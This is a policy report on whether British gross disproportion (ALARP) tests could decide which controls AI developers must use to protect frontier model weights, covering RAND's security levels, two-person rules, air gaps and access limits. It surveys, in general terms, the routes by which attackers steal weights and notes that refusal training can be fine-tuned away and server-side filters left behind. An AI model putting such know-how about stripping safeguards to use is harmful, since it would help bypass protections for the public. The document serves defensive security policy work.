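# Gross disproportion tests for deciding which controls on AI model weights are required

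## Model weights and the three costly controls

A gross disproportion test determines which precautions the law requires of whoever creates a danger. The best-known one is in British health and safety law, which requires an organisation to take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test was developed for physical dangers, such as a roof fall in a mine or a leak at a chemical plant. An AI developer could also harm outsiders by losing control of the files that hold its most capable models. Some of the measures that would best protect those files would also slow the developer's own research, and security specialists disagree about whether they are worthwhile. The British test is one of several ways to settle that disagreement.

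A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer feeds enormous quantities of text through a network and gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs become useful. The finished numbers are the model weights, and they encode the model's capabilities. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) fill terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024). This report from the American research organisation, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, has become the common reference on protecting model weights.

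Weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cited 2024 figures of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers to run the model on and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

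The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, most of which run on the developer's servers and are not copied with the weights. These include filters that screen requests, logs that reveal suspicious patterns and the power to close an account. Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, as the security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Fable 5 has broader filters around it. A model can also be trained to refuse dangerous requests, and that safeguard is in the weights, but whoever holds the file can train the model further until the refusals fade, at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

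### How thieves could get them

RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer and reach its model weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Most have worked against real organisations, though seldom against AI companies. They can be grouped into four routes without much distortion.

Remote intrusion is the most familiar kind of attack. An attacker exploits a software flaw, tricks an employee into giving up a password, breaks the system that checks permissions, or finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Even an ordinary flaw can be enough. RAND noted that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, left unpatched for more than two years after a fix came out. State agencies can also draw on stocks of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Because an agency reuses these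 tools across many operations, one more attack costs it far less than the price of developing the tool would suggest.

Insiders are the second route. A foreign service or a competitor can bribe an employee, blackmail one, or get its own candidate hired. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but came to agree that insiders are a significant danger. Intruders can pose a similar danger, since a hacker who has taken over an engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can.

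Another route is physical access, which ranges from planting a device in a data centre to an armed break-in. RAND mentioned a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives its owner full remote control of a computer. The last route is through suppliers, and includes tampered equipment, compromised code that the developer builds into its own, and contractors who already hold sensitive information.

RAND was firm that heavy spending against one route of attack does not make up for a gap in another. This makes it harder to value any single control, because its value depends on which other routes are still open.

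### The five security levels

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five grades of capability and asked experts how feasible each attack would be for each grade. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers of the matching grade, and listed benchmark measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures closest to the three controls |
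|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks; insiders not covered | Weights kept only on servers; logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person; interfaces that resist copying; fewer people with access |
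| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

RAND described SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but it was less confident about SL5, the highest level, which it described as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

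These benchmarks are expert judgements, and they become less certain at higher security levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On what it takes to stop states, their views ranged from thinking SL3 measures would suffice against everybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced attackers. They disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of both the effectiveness and the cost of these measures varied widely. Any test that weighs cost against benefit depends on those two estimates.

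### The three controls

A *two-person rule* requires a second authorised person to take part in or approve any sensitive action, such as copying weights to a new machine. It stops an insider acting alone, or an outsider who has taken over a single employee's account. It does not prevent collusion, careless approval, or attacks that bypass the approval system, whether through a software flaw, a stolen disk or a supplier's tampered part.

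An *air-gapped cluster* is a group of AI computers with no network connection to outside systems. The isolation keeps out ordinary remote intruders and removes the easiest way to move terabytes of data out of the building. The cluster is still vulnerable to staff who can bring in a storage device and to hardware altered before delivery. RAND's list of attacks also includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

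*Restricted researcher access* limits which staff, and which software agents acting for them, can read, copy or use weights. This leaves fewer people for an attacker to bribe, blackmail or deceive, and a researcher whose interface returns results but never the file has no copy of the weights to take. The limits protect much less against administrators who must keep some access, intruders who break the software underneath the interface, or theft of the machines.

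RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure without an aggressive cut, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that better interfaces would ease the conflict, since most work with a model does not require reading the whole weights file.

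Developers already use milder forms of all three controls. Anthropic lists two-party approval for weight access among its protections. According to Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims*, which relayed a *Financial Times* report, OpenAI keeps important technology on offline computers, blocks outside connections unless someone permits them, and limits which staff can see sensitive algorithms and new products. It is unclear from that article how much of this covers weights. Still, the current dispute is mostly about degree: whether a second person must approve every access to the weights or only bulk copying, and whether to isolate only the machines that store the weights or the whole research cluster.

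### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account Daily Sabah carried, could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company. Reuters also mentioned security assessments behind the story, but did not name an assessor or describe a method. Those missing details matter because no body certifies companies against RAND's levels, and RAND itself called matching real systems to security requirements difficult and even controversial. The assessments concern how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model, according to newmoney's account of the *Financial Times* report.

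One on-the-record critic, Brianna Rosen, told the newspaper that both companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", in a quotation that The Free Press Journal (2026) reprinted. Rosen is a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices. She also argues for closer government involvement, so she may not be neutral. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an earlier essay, rated frontier companies slightly higher, broadly at SL3. Something near SL3 seems a fair tentative estimate. OpenAI responded, as Newsit reported in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, that model security is among its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. That response is consistent with SL3 but too general to establish it.

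Anthropic's own admissions are better evidence, since a company has little reason to understate its defences. An appendix to its risk report of 14 August 2026 describes how it protects model weights under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is on a separate scale from RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is, those protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and states using novel chains of attack. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi also read the appendix as excluding such states and thought this unacceptable.

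Excluding sophisticated insiders may be a bigger concession than the term suggests. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used it for anyone who had standing access to the systems that process weights, or who could request temporary access. If the company still means that, the exclusion includes the people whom two-person rules and access limits are meant to constrain.

Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. It knows its own defences better than its rivals', though nothing in the December reporting contradicts the claim. The company also expects the problem to get harder, because new data centres from providers of uneven security give attackers more places to try, and attackers' capabilities are improving faster than defences. Theft of the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as developers close off other ways of getting unguarded use of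 a model, for instance by checking customers' identities more strictly.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave the network. Anthropic blacked out the caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether two-party approval has an exception.

### Who decides, and by what test

Rosen's list of what the companies would need includes isolating systems from external networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement needs someone to set it and a rule for how far it goes. RAND supplied neither, and said that its levels help to predict what a set of measures will achieve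 but do not imply what outcome anyone ought to demand.

There are four main ways to decide which controls a developer must adopt. Under the British gross disproportion test, the developer must adopt a control unless it can show that the cost is far above the benefit, and a regulator may reject its reasoning. Under a plain balance of cost and benefit, the control is required only if its benefit to everyone, including outsiders, is at least as large as its cost. Under the firm's own economic optimum, the developer spends on security until another dollar would save it less than a dollar of its own expected losses, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it also causes losses for the firm. Under fixed requirements, a legislator, regulator or customer lists the controls, and the developer must have them whatever they cost.

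No regulator appears to have applied the gross disproportion test to model weights. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which uses the test most, developed its method for risks of death and injury at work and around industrial sites. Using the test to decide whether a two-person rule or an air-gapped cluster is required therefore extends an existing method to a new kind of hazard, and AI developers have no known legal duty to follow the result.

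## How Britain's safety regulator applies the gross disproportion test

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes its test from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A large part of the side of an underground road had fallen on a mineworker and killed him. The side gave way at a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge accepted that no inspection could have revealed it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by showing that securing the road was not "reasonably practicable".

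*The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) traces the arguments through the law report. The Board's lawyers said that there had been no sign of the defect, and that propping every road in every mine against invisible defects would be an impossible burden. The claimant's lawyers argued that the court should not hear evidence about cost at all. The trial judge found for the Board. All three appeal judges reversed him, but they accepted that cost could be a defence.

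HSE still quotes Lord Justice Asquith's description of the test. The owner weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if it shows a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". It must make this comparison before any accident happens.

The Board had not compared the risk with the cost beforehand. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short summary of the case, its officials had never considered whether to support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had supports. The Board also did not give the court enough evidence to make the comparison afterwards. It had to prove that timbering the road was not worth the money, and it lost because it had no proof. The judges therefore never had to decide whether the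 timbering was worth the money.

The judges disagreed about which roads the calculation should cover. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where the man died, which was 400 yards long and already secure for about half its length. Asquith thought the calculation should cover all the Board's roads, because nobody could predict where a glassy slant would appear. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at the one road, but would have considered a plan for securing the rest in order of priority, since the Board had taken over the nation's mines less than a year earlier. HSE now expects a dutyholder (the organisation that creates the risk and must show that it has done enough) to do both calculations, starting with the whole system. If a precaution would cost too much to apply everywhere, HSE still expects it in the places where the risk is unusually high or the cost unusually low.

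The word "gross" was Asquith's. Lord Atkin, whose 1938 judgment about an unguarded machine guided all three judges, had written only of "disproportionate" time, trouble and expense. Tucker said that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost". HSE reads this remark as support for a bias that grows with the risk, but concedes that no authoritative case law considers the point. The legal basis is fairly thin for a rule with such large consequences, and lawyers still dispute it. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a judge in the UK's highest court who in 2011 called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". A taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed reform in November 2025.

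Gilles doubted that the tilt toward safety changes many verdicts in ordinary negligence cases, because English judges weigh cost and risk by intuition and seldom use figures. HSE uses figures, at least for the larger hazards, and in those cases the tilt can change the answer a great deal.

### Three regions of risk

Before it weighs a precaution, HSE considers how large the risk already is. It developed this approach for nuclear power. A recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, led HSE to publish a comparison of nuclear risks with other risks in February 1988. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to every hazard at work. The document divides risks into three regions, with indicative limits for a person's annual risk of death.

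| Region | Yearly chance of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The activity stops whatever its benefits, unless the risk comes down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) |
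| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the dutyholder must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

The upper limits rarely matter. In 1999/2000 the yearly chance of death was about 1 in 15,000 for British miners and quarry workers and about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), so even these dangerous trades were well inside the middle region. HSE describes all three limits as guidelines to apply with common sense. It also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it properly.

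HSE's approach combines a fixed limit on risk, set by the top region, with the gross disproportion test. The limit gives every individual some protection, however profitable the activity. The test applies mostly below the limit, and high cost alone does not make a precaution optional if the risk without it would be unacceptable.

Limits on each person's risk can miss a hazard that poses a small risk to each of many people but could harm them all at once. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites. It regards an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that threshold equals an average of one death per century, which would seem low if the deaths came from scattered accidents. HSE argues that people object more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten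 accidents that kill one each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this.

The figure comes from one government's judgment about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers considered the risk from a cluster of industrial installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the figure might not be suitable even for burst dams or crushes at sports grounds, so it would be a poor guide to the theft of an AI model.

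### The formula and the factor

For risks that fall between the limits, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* reduces the weighing to one comparison. A dutyholder may refuse a measure only if:

**cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor**

The cost is what the dutyholder would sacrifice, minus any savings from the measure. The benefit is the money value of the harm the measure can be expected to prevent. The dutyholder can reject the measure only if the cost exceeds the benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1, this is a simple comparison of cost and benefit. With a factor of 10, the dutyholder must spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of harm.

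HSE has never fixed the factor. It says it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and that its staff must judge each case on its circumstances. It does have rules of thumb, and reports that its nuclear inspectors started from figures it had submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. On those figures, the size of the risk matters at least as much as who bears it, since the factor for low risks to the public is below the maximum for workers.

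The HSE division that oversaw chemical plants and other hazardous installations tied the factor to the three regions. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* puts the factor at at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for a risk close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. In between, inspectors use professional judgement. They treat a ratio of cost to benefit of 2 or less as a reason to insist on the measure, because the estimates are too rough to distinguish 2 from 1.

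The disproportion factor has no agreed upper limit. It is "rarely" above about 30, according to *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), a set of slides that an HSE specialist inspector presented to pipeline operators. The checklist describes a factor over 10 as unlikely in its example of a deadly explosion. A dutyholder near the top of the tolerable region therefore cannot be sure in advance how much it may have to spend.

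### A cost-benefit analysis, step by step

HSE uses formal analysis mainly for major hazards and new technologies, and only after it has checked whether the dutyholder follows established good practice. The analysis starts from the present situation and covers what each possible measure would add to it.

The analyst has to put a money value on the harm. For deaths, HSE uses the value of preventing a fatality, which was £1,336,800 in the 2003 figures still in its checklist. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If the average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, 100,000 people would together pay about £1 million to avoid one expected death. HSE doubles the value for deaths from cancer because it believes people will pay more to avoid them.

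The checklist works through the example of an imaginary chemical plant with 25 years left to run. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and analysts put its frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year. Each row of the calculation multiplies the number of people by the value of preventing harm to one person, the yearly frequency and 25 years.

| Harm | People | Value for each | Benefit over 25 years |
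|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Eliminating the risk of the explosion is therefore worth £9,283. HSE multiplies this by a factor of 10 because the consequences would be so severe, and concludes that spending about £93,000 might be reasonably practicable. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

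The sum is small because the explosion is so unlikely. HSE's beginner's guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, makes this easy to forget. HSE writes there that spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion "capable of killing 150 people" is obviously proportionate. But at the frequency and plant life in the checklist, preventing 150 deaths is worth only about £50,000. The £1 million would be 20 times the benefit, and a company could refuse to spend it under a factor of 10. Spending it is obviously proportionate only if the explosion is a good deal more likely than the checklist assumes.

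The checklist describes its calculation as a coarse screen. A fuller analysis has further steps, which an invented measure can illustrate. Suppose a pressure-relief system would eliminate the explosion risk at the same plant and cost £40,000 to install and £2,000 a year to maintain.

**Discounting.** Analysts give less weight to costs and benefits further in the future, because people generally prefer benefits sooner and costs later. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year and health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5%. The rate for benefits is lower because HSE assumes that the value people place on safety rises by about 2% a year as they grow richer, which offsets part of the 3.5%. Over 25 years, discounting reduces the cost of the relief system from £90,000 to about £73,000 and its benefit from £9,283 to about £7,700.

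Discounting at two rates favours measures whose costs are spread over time, because future costs shrink faster than future benefits. If a measure is paid for entirely at the start, discounting reduces its benefit but not its cost.

To annualise the figures, the analyst adds up the discounted costs and the discounted benefits and divides each total by the number of years. The relief system then has an annual cost of about £2,900 and an annual benefit of about £310. The ratio is still about 9.5, but annual figures make it easier to compare measures that have a large initial cost with measures that have a steady cost.

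**Offsetting savings.** If the relief system also reduced other maintenance costs by £500 a year, HSE would subtract that from the cost, and the ratio would fall to about 8.4. HSE does not usually add such savings to the benefits, so the factor does not multiply them. At a factor of 10, preventing £1 of harm can justify spending £10, but saving the dutyholder £1 justifies spending only £1.

The company has to install the relief system if the factor is 10, but it could refuse if the factor is 3 or under a plain balance of costs and benefits. The engineering and the estimates are the same in all three cases.

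**Sensitivity analysis.** The analyst then varies the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds. HSE expects this above all from a dutyholder that wants to refuse a measure. According to the checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and a refusal is not compelling if the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin, unless the analysis already used the extreme value. Suppose a different measure for the chemical plant cost £200,000. That is about 22 times the undiscounted benefit, which is well above a disproportion factor of 10 but less than three times that factor. The company would have to show that its inputs were already cautious, or accept that it could not comfortably refuse the measure unless the cost reached about £280,000.

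The sensitivity analysis can matter as much as the disproportion factor, and it can matter more when the frequency of an accident is in doubt, because the hazardous installations division warned that such estimates may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Where serious harm was plausible and the evidence was too uncertain to rule a measure out, the division told inspectors to apply the precautionary principle, under which measures that looked reasonable at first sight should go ahead.

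When several measures pass the test, HSE expects the dutyholder to adopt the option or combination that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, even if a less protective option is significantly cheaper. HSE may require more of a new plant than of an old one, partly because retrofitting costs more and partly because an old plant has fewer years left in which the measure can prevent harm.

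The arithmetic would be the same for stolen model weights if someone could put a monetary value on the harm. Suppose an AI developer faces a 10% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $2bn and everyone else an expected $10bn. A control that halved that chance would save the developer an average of $100m a year and outsiders $500m. If the factor applies only to the benefit to outsiders, the developer could refuse the control if it cost more than $600m a year at a factor of 1, $1.6bn at a factor of 3, or $5.1bn at a factor of 10. In this invented example, the most the developer might have to spend is more than eight times as high at a factor of 10 as at a factor of 1.

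### Why HSE tilts the scales

HSE describes the test as "a transparent bias on the side of health and safety". Its guide for new staff says the process is "not one of balancing the costs and benefits of measures". Staff are to presume that the dutyholder will adopt a measure unless the dutyholder shows why it should not.

One practical argument for this is that the dutyholder knows its own plant, has the records and can commission the studies. If the regulator had to prove that each precaution was worthwhile, a dutyholder could protect itself by never looking into the risk, much as the Coal Board's officials had never considered whether to prop the road. Putting the burden of proof on the dutyholder removes that advantage. But this argument supports the burden of proof more clearly than it supports the disproportion factor, because a court could require the dutyholder to prove that a precaution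 costs more than it is worth without requiring the cost to be grossly disproportionate.

Uncertainty is a better reason for the factor. HSE argues that a larger factor at higher risks partly compensates for imprecise estimates, because a mistake then means more unexpected deaths and injuries. This argument depends on underestimating the risk being worse than overestimating it, since an underestimate leads to deaths while an overestimate wastes some of the company's money. HSE also notes that the uncertainty is usually greatest for rare events with severe consequences. However, a dutyholder may count the same uncertainty more than once if it uses cautious inputs, applies a factor of 10 and then has to clear a further margin for sensitivity.

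The bias also protects people who did not choose the risk. The company pays for a precaution but its neighbours receive much of the protection, so the company has a reason to find the precaution too expensive. Rushton's slides quote a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who warned that risk data can be manipulated to support any conclusion. A large factor makes this harder, because a slightly optimistic estimate is no longer enough to justify refusing a precaution. HSE wrote in 2001 that it wanted to reassure the public that industry, under economic pressure, would not be free to impose intolerable risks. Of the reasons for the bias, this one probably applies best to AI developers, because the people a stolen model might harm have no say in how well the developer guards it.

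### What the calculation cannot settle

HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis "cannot form the sole argument of an ALARP decision". A dutyholder cannot use one to avoid a specific legal duty, to justify a risk in the unacceptable region or to excuse evidently poor engineering. HSE's inspectors consider the analysis alongside professional judgement and, for high hazards, public feeling about the risk. The courts make the final decision on whether a dutyholder has complied with the law.

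Many decisions don't involve a formal analysis. HSE expects the dutyholder to adopt a measure without detailed calculations if it is cheap and clearly reduces the risk, and common sense is enough to reject one that is very expensive and would barely change the risk.

The test is also less demanding than a factor of 10 might suggest. HSE tells its staff that they cannot insist on every possible control, and that some accidents will happen even when a company has done everything the law requires. Rushton gave the example of a hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing two people, at a plant with 20 years left to run. Removing the hazard was worth about £5,000, so even at a factor of 10 the company would not have to spend more than about £50,000. In his experience, cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten plausible proposals for reducing risk. He suggested, with a question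 mark, that its use had brought "some limited improvement" in safety.

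## Good practice as the baseline before any weighing

HSE makes most of its decisions without a cost-benefit analysis. An inspector usually compares a site's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the established precautions for that kind of risk, and expects the dutyholder to have those in place before anyone weighs costs. The weighing applies to measures beyond good practice and to hazards so new that no good practice exists.

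HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) sets out the order of work for the more dangerous sites. The dutyholder first reviews how an accident could happen and what precautions are already in place. It then identifies the relevant good practice and complies with it as far as it applies. It considers further measures to reduce the risk only after that, and adopts those that are reasonably practicable. For a familiar hazard, the dutyholder can often stop at good practice. It may have to go further if one event could harm many people and the established precautions don't fully cover the circumstances. Both conditions fairly describe the theft of a frontier model.

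The baseline applies however unlikely the accident is. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for major chemical sites, quoted the principle from HSE's 2001 framework that controls must implement authoritative good practice "irrespective of situation based risk estimates". This principle would be useful for model weights because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a theft is. A developer that put the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 would need the same basic precautions as one that put it at 1 in 10.

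Starting with good practice also changes the calculation for every further measure. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) points out that an expensive measure may be reasonably practicable on its own but not once a simpler measure has removed some of the risk. Suppose that isolating the invented developer's cluster would halve the remaining chance of theft. At the original 10% a year, and with a factor of 10, the developer might have to spend up to $5.1bn a year on isolation. If good practice has already cut the chance to 5%, the limit falls to $2.55bn. The baseline can therefore matter as much as the choice of factor.

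### What makes a practice relevant and good

HSE defines good practice as the standards for controlling risk that it has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a dutyholder applies them properly to a relevant case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the same duty at nuclear sites, explains "practice", "good" and "relevant" separately in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. A "practice" can be a piece of equipment, a training routine or a way of making decisions. "Good" means good enough to meet the legal duty. Best practice is a higher standard than the law requires, and inspectors should not normally consider it. "Relevant" means the practice suits the circumstances. A bank's method of guarding its encryption keys might be good without being relevant to a file of several terabytes that hundreds of researchers need to use.

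Before HSE recognises a practice, it checks that whoever formulated it took account of risk, cost and technical feasibility. The practice must have a clear scope and be either written down or well established in the industry. HSE also prefers precautions that eliminate a hazard or control it by physical engineering, with as little reliance as possible on procedures that people have to follow.

The preference for engineered controls over procedures would, on its own, rank an air gap above a two-person rule. An air gap is an engineered control, as is an interface that never returns the weights file. A two-person rule is a procedure, and a weak one if the second person approves every request without reading it. It becomes closer to an engineered control if software blocks the release of the weights without two separate approvals. The check also includes the cost of each practice, and the air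 gap probably costs the most of the three controls.

HSE forms its view of good practice by talking to employers, trade associations, unions, safety professionals, suppliers and other government departments. ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice come first. If a prosecutor proves that a dutyholder ignored such a code, the court will find the dutyholder at fault unless the dutyholder can show that it complied with the law in some other way. Published guidance from regulators comes next, then other written sources such as industry guidance and national standards, and finally unwritten custom.

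ONR acknowledges that relevant good practice "has no legal basis". Regulators use it as a policy, but Parliament never enacted it. A dutyholder may do something else if it still reduces the risk as far as the law requires.

### Why a dutyholder cannot argue below the baseline

A dutyholder may replace good practice with something equally effective, but it may not offer less protection because good practice is expensive. HSE's cost-benefit checklist rules out using an analysis to argue against relevant good practice unless the alternative is "unequivocally" at least as effective. This is because, according to HSE, the cost, feasibility and remaining risk "will also have been considered when the good practice was established". If each company could reopen the question with its own figures, a company could use optimistic estimates to justify less protection than the agreed standard provides.

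HSE does consider cost for existing installations. If an old plant cannot meet all current good practice at reasonable cost, HSE expects its owner to look for partial upgrades or alternatives. By the same reasoning, a developer planning a new data centre would face a stricter baseline than one whose researchers already depended on a cluster built without isolation.

Suppose a safety device on an ageing oil or gas platform breaks, and the operator argues that repairing it would cost grossly more than it is worth because the platform will close in a few years. Oil & Gas UK calls this argument "reverse ALARP" and rejects it, reasoning that the operator installed the device in the first place, so repairing it must be good practice. The operator can leave the device broken only if the original reason for it has gone, for example because the hazard no longer exists.

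This reasoning is too strong as a general rule. HSE lets a company relax a standard it set for itself above good practice, as long as the company still meets the standard HSE accepts. A company that could never withdraw a stricter precaution would have a reason not to try one. For major hazards, though, HSE expects relaxations to be exceptional, for instance when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought.

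Suppose a developer voluntarily adopted two-person approval and later found that it slowed research. Oil & Gas UK's reasoning would require the developer to keep it, while HSE's would allow the developer to drop it if the remaining controls met recognised good practice. However, there is no recognised standard for model weights that the developer could rely on.

### What could count as good practice for weights

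HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves its detailed guidance on ALARP for work so unusual that good practice "is not yet established", or for work that carries a risk of disaster. Guarding frontier weights arguably meets both descriptions. Good practice can still be useful, since ONR notes that it can apply to security duties as well as safety duties. But the available candidates would all be company custom or written standards that no safety regulator has approved, which are at the lower end of ONR's ranking.

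The most detailed candidate for a good-practice baseline is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026. It provides a standard set of 262 controls to protect weights from organised cybercrime and insiders. SL3 is the middle of RAND's five security levels. The controls address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months.

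RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This supports treating RAND's list as good practice, because a national standards body is a more authoritative source than a research organisation. The NIST catalogue includes all three of the costly controls (approval by two people, giving each user the least access the job requires, and isolating parts of a system), so it can't be used to decide which of them belong at SL3.

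RAND's 2024 benchmarks are a better guide, since they left isolation to SL4 and SL5 but put the other two controls at SL3. The 2026 proposal therefore probably includes a two-person rule and restricted access in some form, but not an air-gapped research cluster. The timetable also makes an air-gapped cluster less likely, because a whole research cluster would be hard to move offline in stages within a year.

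The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more official standing. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures apply to the most capable models. Signatories give access to unreleased weights only to the people and software that need it, and audit those permissions at least every six months. They also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, and run background checks on staff who could obtain access. None of these measures amounts to a two-person rule or an air gap. A signatory can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, which is close to HSE's rule for departing from good practice.

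Company frameworks are harder to compare, partly because some set a goal and others list measures. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend security levels from RAND's scale for models with particular dangerous capabilities, which leaves the choice of controls largely open. Anthropic names specific controls, such as two-party approval. OpenAI reportedly uses offline computers and limits staff access, but some of these measures may not cover weights.

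The frameworks also cover different attackers. RAND's SL3 proposal covers insiders, and signatories to the EU Code must also plan for them, but Anthropic's published protections leave sophisticated insiders out of scope. A company can therefore follow its own framework and still fall short of what outside experts recommend for protecting weights from its staff.

The evidence for stricter isolation consists almost entirely of recommendations, which do not show that it is established practice. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities with rigorous partitions and "data diodes", devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND believes that developers could build these facilities now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. However, they are for running finished models. A research cluster is harder to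 isolate because staff constantly change the models and the code.

### Sorting the three controls

A control can reasonably be called good practice if several developers use it, independent documents recommend it, and the measure used is roughly the same as the one recommended. Restricted access comes closest to meeting this standard. The EU Code, RAND and NIST all recommend some form of it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic limit access to sensitive material. The case for two-person approval is weaker, since RAND and NIST support it but the clearest public example is one company, whose redactions may hide exceptions. There is no real case yet for calling a fully air-gapped research cluster good practice.

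| Control | Probably inside good practice | Left to be weighed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted researcher access | Access only for people and software that need it, with regular audits | Cutting the list to a few dozen people; barring most researchers from reading weights at all |
| Two-person rule | A second approval before anyone copies weights in bulk or grants new access to them | A second approval for every use of the weights |
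| Air-gapped cluster | Nothing that isolates a whole cluster | Isolating the machines that store weights; isolating the research cluster |

The first column is a judgement about where a regulator would probably start, and its two-person entry is the least certain. If a regulator accepted that column, the invented developer could not cite lost research time as a reason to refuse any of the measures in it, though it could offer an equally effective substitute. The disproportion factor would matter for the second column.

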